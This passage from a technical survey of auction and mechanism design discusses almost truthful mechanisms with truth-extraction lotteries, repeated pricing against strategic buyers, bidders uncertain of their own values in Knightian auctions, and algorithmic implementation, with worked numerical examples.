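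Fiat and colleagues introduce their mechanism with bidders who would lose up to five cents to raise another bidder's payment by a dollar. This means $\gamma = 0.05$, which gives a useless limit of 3.6 even for two bidders with $q = 0.1$. They acknowledge that $\gamma$ must be extremely small. Their guarantee about bidders' profits holds only if $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n^3$, and they leave open whether another mechanism could do better.

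The argument also has a gap, because the limit of $2\eta$ on the change in a rival's profit assumes that the rival bids her true value, while dominance requires a comparison against every possible rival bid. Suppose an altruistic bidder with value 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.001$ faces a rival who values the good at 0.2 but bids 0.8001. If the altruist bids truthfully, the rival wins, pays 0.8 and loses 0.6. If the altruist bids 0.9, the altruist wins, loses 0.0001 and spares the rival that loss. Given how much the altruist cares about the rival, this outcome is worth 0.0005 more to her than the outcome of bidding truthfully. After allowing for the probability that the auction runs, she gains 0.00045, which exceeds the lottery penalty of 0.00025. Bidding truthfully therefore does not dominate a bid of 0.9, even though that bid is 0.1 from her value and so outside the calculated limit of 0.072.

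For a single item, one can repair the argument by comparing distant bids with a bid $\gamma$ away from the value. In the example, a bid of 0.801 dominates 0.9. If the rival bids between the two, the altruist loses at least 0.001 by winning, which is more than she cares about saving the rival. A distant bid can then help her only by changing the price that a winning rival pays. With one item, only one rival can win, so this is worth at most $\gamma$ per unit of distance. When $q$ is small, every surviving bid lies within

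$$\frac{2n(1-q)\gamma}{q}$$

of the bidder's value. At $\gamma = 0.001$ and $q = 0.1$, this limit is 0.036 for two bidders and 0.18 for ten. The prediction for ten bidders is therefore informative after all if the auctioneer sells a single item.

### Choosing locations for public facilities

Nissim and colleagues apply the method to a problem without payments. Suppose $n$ residents live along a street of length 1, and a planner wants to place $K$ libraries to minimize the average distance to the nearest one. Each resident reports where she lives, and may lie to get a library placed closer to her.

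The planner usually runs the exponential mechanism from the previous section, which makes plans with shorter average distances more likely. Moving one report by $\eta$ changes the average distance under any plan by at most $\eta/n$. A resident can therefore gain at most $2\varepsilon\eta$ by lying, a bound proportional to the size of the lie.

With probability $q$, the planner instead runs a lottery:

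1. She picks a gap at random from $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \ldots, 1/2^m$.
2. She places one library at a random point and all the others at a single point that far to its right.
3. She assigns each resident to the library closer to her *reported* address, and the resident must use it.

Suppose a resident reports an address at distance $\eta$ to the left of her home. With probability $1/m$, the planner picks the gap that lies between $\eta/4$ and $\eta/2$. The left library then lands between the reported address and the midpoint of the lie with probability at least $\eta/2$. In that case the resident must use the left library, although the right one is closer to her home by at least $\eta/4$. In all other cases the lie gains her nothing. Multiplying these numbers gives an expected loss of at least

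$$\frac{\eta^2}{8m}.$$

A bidder who bids above the true value loses at least as much as one who bids below it. The argument applies only to bids that differ from the true value by at least $1/2^{m-1}$, because the planner never picks a gap smaller than $1/2^m$.

Reporting truthfully dominates when $q\eta^2/8m$ exceeds $2\varepsilon\eta$. Surviving reports therefore lie within $16m\varepsilon/q$ or $1/2^{m-1}$ of the true address, whichever is larger. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $m = 5$ and $q = 0.1$, these two distances are 0.08 and 0.0625, so no surviving report is more than 0.08 from the resident's home.

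This limit does not depend on the number of residents, because the lottery tests them all at once. An auctioneer with a single item can test only one bidder at a time, so her lottery weakens as the number of bidders grows. A large population still helps the planner, because it lets the exponential mechanism find good locations even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

Nissim and colleagues use this to make both the lies and the lottery's cost vanish as the population grows. With their choice of $\varepsilon$, $m$ and $q$, surviving reports lie within about

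$$\frac{12\sqrt{K+1}\,\ln n}{n^{1/3}}$$

of the truth. Whichever of these reports the residents choose, the expected average distance exceeds the shortest possible by at most

$$\frac{32\sqrt{K+1}\,\ln n}{n^{1/3}}$$

when $n$ is large enough. For two libraries and a billion residents, their choice of $m$ is 3, so a resident may still misreport her address by up to a quarter of the street. The limit on the extra distance is then about 1.15, which is longer than the street. For a trillion residents, the two limits are 0.03 and 0.15. The theorem proves that the error disappears eventually, but it gives no useful guarantee for a real town. If residents can report only points on a fixed grid, every lie has a minimum cost, as in the monopolist's case. Truth then strictly dominates, and the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

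### Repeated auctions that learn from bids

Sellers who deal with the same buyers every day often use past bids to set new prices. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) describes a seller who charges 0.5 on the first day and, on each later day, charges the price that would have earned the most from all earlier bids. Bidding truthfully is optimal for a buyer who considers only that day's sale, but a buyer who expects to return has a reason to bid low. If today's price is above her value, she loses nothing by bidding very low and may lower tomorrow's price. If it is below her value, she can bid exactly the price and still get the good. With such bids, prices may eventually fall close to zero.

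Their solution again combines a limit on the gain from lying with a random penalty. With probability $q$, the seller picks a random price from a grid with steps of $q$. Otherwise, she uses the price that looks best according to a record of past bids, to which she has added random noise. A bid more than $2q$ from the buyer's value then costs her at least $q^3/2$ on the same day. If each buyer takes part on at most $\tau$ days, the noise limits her future gain to about $2\varepsilon\tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter. The seller sets

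$$q = (4\tau\varepsilon)^{1/3},$$

which makes the loss at least as large as the gain. With $\tau = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.000025$, for example, $q$ is 0.1 and bids lie within 0.2 of the buyers' values.

Huang and colleagues note that earlier designers used differential privacy to limit how much a bidder gains by lying, while they use it to limit how far her bid is from her true value. But their interval describes equilibrium bids, because the proof assumes a buyer follows her best strategy on all later days. It also assumes buyers cannot see the bids or results on days they are absent.

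Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, limit the gain more simply. Their seller learns from only a small, secret and random proportion $\rho$ of the rounds, and charges a uniformly random price with probability $q$. A buyer values profit in the next round at $\beta$ times as much as profit now. If the seller learns from a misreport, it can change the buyer's future profit by at most $2\beta/(1-\beta)$, so her expected gain is at most $2\rho\beta/(1-\beta)$. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the lie, so the interval involves a square root. Apart from a small allowance for rounding, every bid in every Nash equilibrium lies within

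$$4\sqrt{\frac{\rho\beta}{(1-\beta)q}}$$

of the buyer's value.

The seller has to learn very slowly to make this interval narrow. Huh and Kandasamy choose $\rho$ so that bids stay within $q/4$ of the values. For $q = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, bids stay within 0.025 of the values, but the seller learns from only about one round in 18 million.

The result is stated for equilibria, but the argument seems to apply to undominated strategies as well. It starts with a strategy in which a buyer sometimes bids too far from her true value, and replaces one such bid with the true value. The buyer then continues as if she had made the original bid. The other buyers never see the bid, so nothing changes afterwards unless the seller learns from that round. This comparison does not require the other buyers to choose good strategies.

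In *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025) delay the gain agents can get from lying. They consider a planner who repeatedly assigns a resource, such as computing time, while keeping total use within a budget. The planner charges for scarce capacity and updates these charges only at the end of each "epoch", a fixed block of rounds. During an epoch, she occasionally offers the resource to one random agent at a uniformly random price.

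With five agents and epochs of 1,000 rounds, an agent who misreports by 0.001 loses at least $10^{-10}$ on average. If she discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per round and $r$ rounds remain in the epoch, she can gain at most $10 \times 0.9^r$. This exceeds the minimum loss only in about the last 240 rounds of the epoch, so a misreport of 0.001 or more can benefit her only then. Dai and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with few large misreports exists, but they do not show that every equilibrium has this property.

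In the repeated auction that *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) analyses, truthful bidding also weakly dominates every other strategy for bidders whose values are at or below a certain threshold. Truthful bidding is best for them in each round, and their bids do not affect how the others bid later.

Every agent can report exactly truthfully in equilibrium if agents choose their reports from a list, as in the monopolist's lottery. Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, extend that lottery to many rounds. If the penalty for misreporting is large enough relative to what agents can gain in future rounds, reporting truthfully in every round is a best reply to others who do the same. They note that with continuous values the smallest penalty approaches zero, so the method can make reports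 only approximately truthful.

All these methods rely on buyers who discount the future or take part in only a small share of the rounds. If a single buyer returns in all $T$ rounds and cares about them equally, Huh and Kandasamy prove that a seller who posts prices cannot both learn well and keep the buyer truthful. For some sequence of values between 0 and 1, any posted-price mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium earns at least $T/4$ less than the best fixed price.

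## Surviving bids when bidders are unsure of their own values

Every interval so far rests on the assumption that the bidder knows exactly what the good is worth to her. Chiesa and colleagues, in *Knightian Auctions*, doubt that a bidder can be sure her value is \$17,975 and not \$18,001. They think a firm that wants an exclusive 25-year licence to make solar panels could easily misjudge the licence's value by more than 50 per cent, because the licence is worth more if the firm's research makes production cheaper.

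### A range of possible values

In the usual model, an unsure bidder has a probability distribution over her own value. If she cares only about expected profit, she can replace the distribution with its average and bid as if that were her value. Chiesa and colleagues instead follow the economist Frank Knight, who suggested in 1921 that people may know only a set of distributions, one of which is right. Replacing each distribution with its average then leaves her with a set of possible values but no probabilities for them.

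Suppose the bidder thinks the good is worth between 0.72 and 0.88 to her. Her own-value uncertainty $\delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values divided by their sum, so here $\delta = 0.16/1.6 = 0.1$. Her true value is therefore within 10 per cent of 0.8, the centre of the range.

When a bidder is unsure of her own value, one bid dominates another if it does at least as well for every value she considers possible, whatever her rivals bid, and does better for at least one combination of her value and their bids. One such combination is enough because switching to the dominating bid never leaves her worse off.

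Many pairs of bids have no ranking for a bidder who is unsure of her value. If the highest rival bid is 0.8, a bid of 0.85 wins and a bid of 0.75 loses. By winning, she loses 0.08 if her value is 0.72 and gains 0.08 if it is 0.88. She has no basis for choosing between the two bids, but she does not consider them equally good. Economists call such preferences *incomplete*.

### The surviving bids in a second-price auction

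Let $\ell$ be the lowest value the bidder considers possible, $h$ the highest, and $p$ the highest rival bid. Bidding $b < \ell$ instead of $\ell$ changes the result only when $p$ lies between the two bids or ties with one of them. In those cases a bid of $\ell$ can win the good for at most $\ell$, and usually for less, so $\ell$ dominates every lower bid. Similarly, $h$ dominates every higher bid, because raising a bid above $h$ can only win the good at a price of at least $h$.

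Every bid from $\ell$ to $h$ survives. Take one of them, $b$, and compare it with any other bid $b'$.

- If $b'$ is lower, suppose her value is $h$ and $p$ falls between the two bids. Then $b$ wins and earns $h - p$, while $b'$ loses and earns nothing.
- If $b'$ is higher, suppose her value is $\ell$ and $p$ falls between the two bids. Then $b'$ wins and loses her $p - \ell$, while $b$ costs her nothing.

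No other bid does at least as well as $b$ in every case. Neither does a random choice among other bids, because it must put some probability on bids below or above $b$. A bidder who considers values from 0.72 to 0.88 possible may therefore make any bid in that range, but no bid outside it.

The interval of surviving bids has no gaps, even if the set of possible values does. Suppose a painting is worth 0.9 to a collector if a master painted it and 0.2 if a pupil did. A bid of 0.5 survives, although she knows the painting is not worth 0.5 to her.

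This interval has a different cause from the one in the almost truthful auction of the earlier sections, although the two look alike to an outside observer. In that auction, a bidder who knew that her value was exactly 0.8 bid less in order to pay less. Here the payment rule gives her no reason to misreport, and the interval arises because she is unsure of her value. A truth-extraction lottery narrows the interval caused by the payment rule but does not narrow the one caused by uncertainty, since each bid from 0.72 to 0.88 survives in the lottery for the same reason as in the auction. When both causes are present, their effects add up. In the two-bidder auction with $\alpha = 0.001$ and a lottery run 10 per cent of the time, a bidder who knows her value would bid at most 0.036 below it. If she knows only that her value is between 0.72 and 0.88, the same calculation allows bids from 0.684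 to 0.88.

*Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2015) extends the result to auctions of several identical goods, where each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. In the multi-unit Vickrey auction, a set of bids survives exactly when the bid for each unit lies between the lowest and highest possible values of that unit.

Proving this takes more care than for one good, because a bidder may bid too much for one unit and too little for another. Suppose the first unit is worth \$100 to \$110 to her, the second \$95 to \$105 and the third \$90 to \$100, and she bids \$113, \$98 and \$80. She never does worse if she moves each bid that is outside its range to the nearest end of that range, and bids \$110, \$98 and \$90. In this auction her own bids don't affect the price of the units she would have won anyway, so raising the third bid matters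 only if it wins her a third unit. She then pays at most \$90 for that unit, which is the least it could be worth to her. Bidding the highest possible value for every unit would not dominate her original bids, and neither would bidding the lowest.

### Why truthful mechanisms fail

A second-price auction is no longer truthful for a bidder who is unsure of her value, since no single bid is best for every value she considers possible. A designer might try to restore truthfulness by asking each bidder to report her full range of possible values, and choosing the winner and payments so that reporting the true range is always at least as good for her as reporting any other.

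Chiesa and colleagues prove that such mechanisms exist but are almost useless. They measure success by the winner's true value as a share of the highest true value among the bidders, in the worst case. Let there be $n$ bidders with whole-number values from 0 to $B$. Let $c$ be the smallest whole number above $(3-\delta)/(2\delta)$. If $B$ is at least $c$, the share that a truthful mechanism can guarantee is at most

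$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{c}{B}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, $(3-\delta)/(2\delta)$ is 14.5, so $c$ is 15. For ten bidders and values up to 1,000, the limit is therefore $0.1 + 15/1000$, or 11.5 per cent. Ignoring the reports and giving the good to a random bidder already guarantees 10 per cent.

The proof relies on the overlap between neighbouring ranges. With $\delta = 0.1$, a bidder whose range is centred on 100 considers the values from 90 to 110 possible, and one whose range is centred on 101 considers the values from 91 to 111 possible. Both ranges include 95. If the bidder's range is the first one, reporting it must earn her at least as much at 95 as reporting the second. If her range is the second one, reporting it must earn her at least as much at 95 as reporting the first. The two reports therefore earn her the same amount at 95, and by the same argument at 105. As before, the payoff from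 a report is a straight line in the bidder's value, and its slope is her chance of winning. Two straight lines that agree at two points are the same line, so both reports give her the same chance of winning.

The same step leads from 101 to 102, and so on up to 1,000, and it also works at every lower centre down to $c = 15$. So a bidder has the same chance of winning whether her range is centred on 15 or on 1,000. If all ten ranges are centred on 15, some bidder has at most a 0.1 chance of winning. Her chance stays the same if the centre of her range moves up to 1,000. If her true value is then 1,000 and the others' values are 15, the winner's value averages at most $0.1 \times 1000 + 0.9 \times 15 = 113.5$.

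Reducing uncertainty barely raises the limit when values are finely graded. If values run up to \$1,000 in steps of one cent, then $B$ is 100,000, and even with $\delta = 0.01$ the limit for ten bidders is 10.15 per cent. When $\delta$ is zero, the ranges are single points that do not overlap, so the proof no longer applies, and the second-price auction guarantees 100 per cent.

### What the second-price auction still guarantees

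The second-price auction does much better if the designer assumes only that bidders avoid dominated bids. Suppose bidder $H$ has the highest true value but bidder $W$ wins. Let $x_H$ and $x_W$ be the centres of their ranges.

1. $W$ bids at most $(1+\delta)x_W$, and $H$ bids at least $(1-\delta)x_H$. Since $W$ wins, $(1+\delta)x_W \ge (1-\delta)x_H$.
2. $W$'s true value is at least $(1-\delta)x_W$, which by the first step is at least $(1-\delta)^2 x_H/(1+\delta)$.
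3. $H$'s true value is at most $(1+\delta)x_H$.

Dividing the second quantity by the third gives the guaranteed share:

$$\left(\frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ this is about 67 per cent, however many bidders take part. The result is this low only when the loser bids the bottom of their range but has a value at the top, and the winner bids the top of their range but has a value at the bottom. Suppose the bidder with the range from 0.72 to 0.88 bids 0.72, and a rival whose range is about 0.589 to 0.72 also bids 0.72 and wins the tie. If the first bidder's value is 0.88 and the rival's is 0.589, the auction achieves $0.589/0.88$, or 67 per cent.

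With whole-number bids and a fixed order for breaking ties, Chiesa and colleagues subtract a small correction, because their proof allows for bids one unit outside the range. At $\delta = 0.1$ the correction is about 1.6 units of value. It disappears if the auctioneer breaks ties at random.

The guarantee falls quickly as uncertainty rises. At $\delta = 0.5$, the paper's figure for the solar licence, it is 11 per cent. With two bidders, choosing the winner at random gives a better guarantee than the second-price auction once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.17. But that comparison overstates the case for a random draw, because the draw's worst case occurs when one bidder's value is close to zero and the other's is not, and the second-price auction then picks the bidder with the higher value.

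### The best possible guarantee

Chiesa and colleagues prove that no deterministic mechanism can do noticeably better than the second-price auction, even if the designer knows $\delta$. A mechanism that chooses the winner partly at random can do better, and they construct one that guarantees

$$\frac{(1-\delta)^2 + 4\delta/n}{(1+\delta)^2} = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\left(\frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2.$$

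No mechanism can exceed this limit by more than $4/B$, and deterministic mechanisms can exceed their own limit by at most the same amount. Both limits require $B$ to be at least $5/\delta$.

| Own-value uncertainty $\delta$ | Second-price auction | Best randomized mechanism, 2 bidders | Best randomized mechanism, 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 91% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 64% | 36% |
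| 0.5 | 11% | 56% | 20% |

These limits are harder to prove than the one for truthful mechanisms, because bidders may now send any kind of message and may have several undominated strategies. The key step is to compare two ranges that share at least two values. In any mechanism with finitely many strategies, each range has an undominated strategy, possibly randomized, such that the two strategies give a bidder almost the same chance of winning whatever her rivals do.

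If the two ranges have an undominated strategy in common, this is immediate. If they have none, every strategy that is undominated for one range is dominated for the other, so the proof can alternate between the ranges, moving each time to a strategy that dominates the last. The payoffs at the shared values never fall along this chain and cannot rise without limit, so eventually two successive strategies earn nearly the same at both shared values. Their chances of winning are then nearly equal too, by the argument about straight lines.

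Now suppose that all bidders have the range from 0.589 to slightly above 0.72 and play these strategies. At least one of them wins with probability at most $1/n$. If her range is instead 0.72 to 0.88, she can still play so that her chance of winning hardly changes. When her true value is 0.88 and everyone else's is 0.589, the good goes to her only about one time in $n$, and otherwise the winner's value is 67 per cent of the maximum. This gives the formula above. In a deterministic mechanism, chance comes only from the bidders' own random choices, so some combination of those choices makes her lose and yields only 67 per cent of the maximum.

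The randomized mechanism calculates a threshold from the bids and divides the chance of winning among the bidders above it, giving higher bidders a larger share. Payments follow the rule that would make truthful bidding best for a bidder who knew her value. With two bidders and $\delta = 0.1$, equal bids each win half of the time. Bids of 0.8 and 0.7 win about 63 and 36 per cent of the time, and otherwise nobody gets the good. If one bid is more than about 1.49 times the other, the lower bidder never wins, but the higher bidder wins only 83 per cent of the time.

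The designer of this mechanism therefore gives up some value in easy cases to protect against hard ones. When the two ranges are so far apart that the right winner is obvious, the second-price auction achieves 100 per cent and the randomized mechanism 83 per cent. The designer also has to know $\delta$, or at least a good upper limit on it, which the second-price auction does not require.

### From one good to many

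For several identical goods, Chiesa and colleagues measure a bidder's uncertainty by the width, in money, of her range of possible values. If no bidder's range for any unit is wider than $w$, the total value achieved by the Vickrey auction of $m$ units is at most $2mw$ below the highest possible. The loss is at most $2w$ per unit because the winner's value may be up to $w$ below her bid, while the value of the bidder who should have won may be up to $w$ above his bid. With ten units worth about a million dollars each and ranges \$100 wide, the auction loses at most \$2,000 out of about \$10 million.

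If the bidders' possible ranges overlap in the right way, no mechanism with finitely many strategies can guarantee a loss much smaller than $2mw(1 - 1/n)$. With ten bidders, this is 90 per cent of the Vickrey auction's worst loss. With two bidders, it is only half, so a better mechanism may exist in that case.

The range also limits reports in many settings that are not auctions. In *Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) study problems where one private number describes each agent, such as what a new bridge is worth to her or what it costs her to carry traffic across her part of a network. They prove that in any mechanism where the truth weakly dominates every other report when agents know their numbers exactly, an unsure agent's undominated reports all lie within her range.

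To see why, let $f(z)$ be an agent's chance of getting what she wants when she reports $z$ and the others' reports are fixed. In a truthful mechanism, $f$ never falls as $z$ rises, and it determines her expected payment up to a constant. If her true value is $v$, reporting the lowest possible value $\ell$ instead of some lower number $b$ changes her payoff by

$$\big[f(\ell) - f(b)\big](v - \ell) + \int_b^{\ell} \big[f(z) - f(b)\big]\,dz.$$

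The integral is what an agent with value exactly $\ell$ would gain by telling the truth. The first term is the extra benefit to an agent whose value is higher. Neither can be negative, so reporting a value below the range never does better than reporting $\ell$.

The condition that truth weakly dominates the alternatives is essential. The shop with a fixed price of 0.5 is truthful, but a buyer with a range from 0.72 to 0.88 earns the same from every report above 0.5, so all of those reports survive.

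Chiesa and colleagues use this theorem to show that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism loses at most $2nw$ in total value when $n$ people decide whether to provide a public good, and at most $2mw$ when a buyer needs a path through a network with $m$ links.

The guarantee no longer holds when bidders can value every bundle of different goods separately. In *Knightian Analysis of the VCG Mechanism in Unrestricted Combinatorial Auctions*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) prove that with two bidders and $m$ goods the VCG mechanism can lose $(2^m - 3)w$.

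Ten goods form 1,023 possible bundles. Suppose the first bidder knows that each bundle is worth between \$9.50 and \$10.50 to her, so $w$ is \$1. She lists the bundles from smallest to largest and reports \$10 for the first, \$11 for the second, and so on up to \$1,032 for all ten goods. Only the first report lies within its range, but the list is undominated. The mechanism uses her reports to compare bundles, and the true values of any two neighbouring bundles on her list might differ by \$1. Any other list would either change the difference between some pair of reports or shift all the reports by the same amount. In both cases, she would earn more with the original list for some combination of rival bids and possible values.

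If a rival values all ten goods at \$1,031.50 or slightly more and reports \$1,031.50, the first bidder wins everything. She pays \$1,031.50 for goods worth at most \$10.50 to her, about 1 per cent of their value to the rival.

It is hard to imagine anyone bidding like this. The example is more useful for showing how easily a strategy can be undominated than for understanding combinatorial auctions. Out of a vast number of cases, one favourable case is enough for a report to remain undominated, even if it is disastrous in most of the others.

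### Bidders who use probabilities or regret

Real bidders may reduce the set of values they consider possible to a single number. An experienced dealer probably has some idea of how likely each value is, in which case she bids the average. The second-price auction is then truthful for her again, and the theorem about truthful mechanisms does not apply. A bidder who judges every outcome by the lowest value she considers possible also has a single undominated bid, which is that value.

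Chiesa and colleagues reply that knowing even one correct distribution is a strong assumption, and that a cautious designer should allow for bidders who do not know it. For a single good, the designer loses nothing by doing so. The average and the lowest value both lie within the bidder's range, so the second-price guarantee also covers bidders who go by either one, even if the designer cannot tell which they use.

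Another possible rule is to minimize *regret*, which here means the most extra profit a bidder could have made by bidding differently, across all her possible values and rival bids. Suppose the bidder with the range from 0.72 to 0.88 bids $b$ in a second-price auction. If her value is 0.88 and she narrowly loses, she misses a gain of about $0.88 - b$. If her value is 0.72 and she narrowly wins, she overpays by about $b - 0.72$. The larger of these two amounts is smallest at $b = 0.8$, the middle of the range.

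Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) prove in *Knightian Robustness from Regret Minimization* that if bidders for bundles minimize regret, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism loses at most $2w$ times the number of bidders or the number of goods, whichever is smaller. In the example with two bidders and ten goods, this limit is \$4, compared with a loss of at least \$1,021 from undominated reports.

Reporting the middle of every range keeps regret to at most $w$, so a bidder who minimizes regret does at least as well. Her report for a bundle may still fall outside its range, but her report for any bundle she wins is within $w$ of the true value. The proof assumes that ties go to smaller bundles. If bidders can also randomize their reports to reduce expected regret, the guarantee is weaker, with a loss roughly proportional to $n^2$.

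Bidders may also combine the two rules, first discarding dominated strategies and then using regret to choose among the rest. In *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* (2014), Chiesa, Micali and Zhu prove that applying the rules in the opposite order leaves the same strategies, those that are both undominated and regret-minimizing. The \$4 limit therefore also applies to bidders who discard dominated strategies first.

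The equivalence holds only if the analyst treats random choices consistently. The trader from the earlier sections earns 1 from stall E if her rival goes north and 2 if the rival goes south, so she can miss out on at most 2 compared with the best stall. With A or D she can miss out on 3. Stall E therefore has the lowest regret of any single stall, yet tossing a coin between A and D dominates it. But if the trader may toss that coin, her expected regret falls to 1.5, so E no longer minimizes regret.

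## Turning a set of surviving bids into a guarantee about the outcome

A designer who knows only which bids survive can find the worst possible outcome, though she cannot predict the actual one. She does this by checking every combination of surviving bids, one from each bidder. The 67 per cent guarantee for bidders who are unsure of their own values came from this kind of calculation.

### The worst combination of bids

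In the almost truthful auction with two bidders, $\alpha = 0.001$ and a lottery that runs 10 per cent of the time, every surviving bid lies at most 0.036 below the bidder's value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.77, the first bidder bids between 0.764 and 0.8, and the second between 0.734 and 0.77.

Welfare, which here means the value of the good to whoever gets it, is lowest if the second bidder wins. This happens if she bids 0.77 and the first bidder bids 0.764, and welfare is then 0.03 lower than if the first bidder had won. The price is lowest if both bid as little as they can. The first bidder then wins and pays $0.999 \times 0.734 + 0.001 \times 0.764$, or about 0.734, instead of the 0.77 paid under truthful bidding. Welfare and the price cannot both be at their lowest in the same auction, because the price is at least 0.764 whenever the second bidder wins.

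The designer doesn't need to know the values to use this method. A bidder with a lower value can win only if the two values differ by at most 0.036, so the auction never loses more welfare than that. Without the lottery, bids can fall to zero, so a bidder with value 0.1 might beat one with value 0.8, and the price might be close to zero.

The lottery often leaves the good unsold, so even with truthful bids its average welfare is only about 0.62 and its average revenue about 0.31. The table combines the auction and the lottery for values of 0.8 and 0.77.

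| | Expected welfare | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, truthful bids | 0.800 | 0.770 |
| Almost truthful auction with lottery, truthful bids | 0.782 | 0.724 |
| Almost truthful auction with lottery, worst bids in the intervals | 0.753 | 0.689 |

The lottery reduces revenue by 0.046, more than the 0.035 that the remaining misreports can cost.

The last row is too pessimistic because the calculated intervals include bids that do not survive. The first bidder's surviving bids start at 0.782 and the second's end at 0.77, so the right bidder always wins. Including bids that do not survive leaves a guarantee valid but may weaken it.

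### When the best strategy is too hard to find

In a complicated auction, neither the designer nor the bidders may be able to work out which strategies are undominated. Babaioff and colleagues propose a standard for such cases, which they call *algorithmic implementation*. The designer names a set $D$ of strategies with two properties:

1. Every combination of strategies from $D$ gives an outcome within a stated factor of the best possible one, and the mechanism runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.
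2. For every strategy outside $D$, some strategy in $D$ dominates it, and a bidder can find that better strategy in polynomial time.

The set $D$ contains every undominated strategy, apart from exact duplicates, but it may also contain dominated strategies that nobody could quickly recognise as dominated. Recommending a single undominated strategy to each bidder would not be enough, because she might have a different plan that the recommended strategy does not dominate, and so have no clear reason to switch.

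Cai, Thomas and Weinberg (2019), in *Implementation in Advised Strategies*, give the example of a buyer who may take any $k$ of $m$ items for free. Her values are *submodular*, meaning an item adds less value the more she already has. Finding her favourite set is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. Only a favourite set is undominated, so a designer who assumes undominated play is assuming that the buyer can solve this problem.

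A fast algorithm can find a set worth at least 63 per cent of the best one. The buyer may well choose a different set, perhaps because she has a better method, but she has no reason to choose one worth less. If $D$ contains every set worth at least as much as the algorithm's, the guarantee holds whichever of them she picks. Cai and colleagues describe the algorithm as "advice" that takes the move a bidder intends to make and returns either the same move or a better one. They show that a guarantee for bidders who follow such advice is essentially equivalent to algorithmic implementation.

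### An auction in which losers double, narrow or retire

Babaioff and colleagues apply their standard to the auction mentioned earlier, in which each bidder wants any one of several equally valued bundles of $m$ goods. Both a bidder's value and her list of bundles are private. For example, the goods might be network links, and a bidder might need to connect two cities by any route.

All values are at least 1. Each bidder starts with a bid of 1 and an "active bundle" that contains all the goods. Each round then has three steps:

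1. The auctioneer goes through the remaining bidders from the highest bid to the lowest. A bidder who was losing may narrow her active bundle to at most $\sqrt{m}$ of its goods, avoiding any that the auctioneer has already set aside for higher bidders with small bundles.
2. The auctioneer compares three possible sets of winners: the previous winners, a set built around the highest bidder, and the bidders with small bundles, accepted in order of their bids. She adds further bidders with small bundles to each set where they fit, and chooses the set with the highest total bids.
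3. Each loser either doubles her bid or retires for good.

The auction ends when every remaining bidder is winning. Each winner receives her active bundle and pays her last bid.

Suppose a bidder has value 10 and would accept either of two routes. She can bid 1, 2, 4 and 8, but not 16. If another bidder is blocking the first route, she can narrow her bundle to the second. This may save her from doubling her bid, but she gives up the first route for good. If she waits, she keeps both routes but has to bid more. Either choice may turn out better, depending on her rivals, so neither dominates the other.

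Other choices are plainly mistakes. A bidder should never bid more than her active bundle is worth to her, and she should not retire while she can still afford to double. If she cannot afford to double again and her active bundle conflicts with all three possible sets of winners, she will lose unless she narrows it now, so she should narrow it to a bundle she wants if one is available.

The set $D$ contains every strategy that avoids these mistakes. A bidder can correct a bad strategy by checking each decision when she reaches it. The hardest check is whether the available goods include a bundle of at most $\sqrt{m}$ goods that she wants. For network routes, this means finding a shortest path, which is easy.

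### Why the order of choices does not affect the guarantee

The proof relies on four facts that hold for every strategy in $D$, so it does not depend on when a bidder narrowed her bundle or how often she doubled before doing so.

- **The auction is short.** Let $v_{\max}$ be the highest value. Suppose a loser still wants to double after $2\log_2 v_{\max}$ rounds. Her bundle must overlap with some winner's. Bundles only shrink, so the two bundles overlapped in every earlier round too, and at least one of the two bidders was losing and had to double each time. But neither can afford to double more than $\log_2 v_{\max}$ times. If the highest value is 1,024, the auction lasts at most 21 rounds, however many bidders take part.
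- **Retiring bidders have bid at least half their value.** The auctioneer therefore never underestimates a losing bidder by more than a factor of two.
- **The bidders who retire in one round are not worth much more than the winners.** Consider the best way of serving those retirees. At most $\sqrt{m}$ of them can receive $\sqrt{m}$ or more goods each, and none of them has bid more than the highest bidder. A retiree who could have used a smaller bundle would have narrowed to it if it had been free. A higher bidder must therefore have held some of its goods. That bidder has at most $\sqrt{m}$ goods, so she can block at most $\sqrt{m}$ such retirees.
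- **Narrowing early does limited harm.** Bidders who narrow for the first time in the same round choose bundles that do not overlap, so the auctioneer could still satisfy all of them at once.

The total of the winning bids never falls from one round to the next, so the proof can compare the retirees from every round with the final winners. Adding up the retirees over all rounds contributes one factor of $\log v_{\max}$, and adding up the bidders who narrowed contributes another. The best possible total value is therefore at most a constant times

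$$\sqrt{m}\,(\log v_{\max})^2$$

times the total value that the auction achieves.

The constant is large, so with a highest value of 1,024 and 10,000 goods, the bounds in the proof multiply to a factor of about 188,000. Giving everything to the bidder with the highest value would come within a factor of 10,000, since at most 10,000 bidders can win anything. The proven guarantee is better than this only when there are more than about 3.4 million goods. The auction may do far better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

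An example with four goods shows that some of the loss is real. The auctioneer knows which single bundle each bidder wants and can always find the set of winners with the highest total bids. Four small bidders want one good each and value it at 8. Four others want the first good, the first two, the first three and all four, with values of 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. Total value is highest, at 32, when the small bidders win. But the small bidders start losing at different times, so they never all bid 8 in the same round. When the largest bidder reaches 16, the small bidders' bids are 8, 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 15. The largest bidder takes the lead and keeps it, so the auction achieves half of the possible value.

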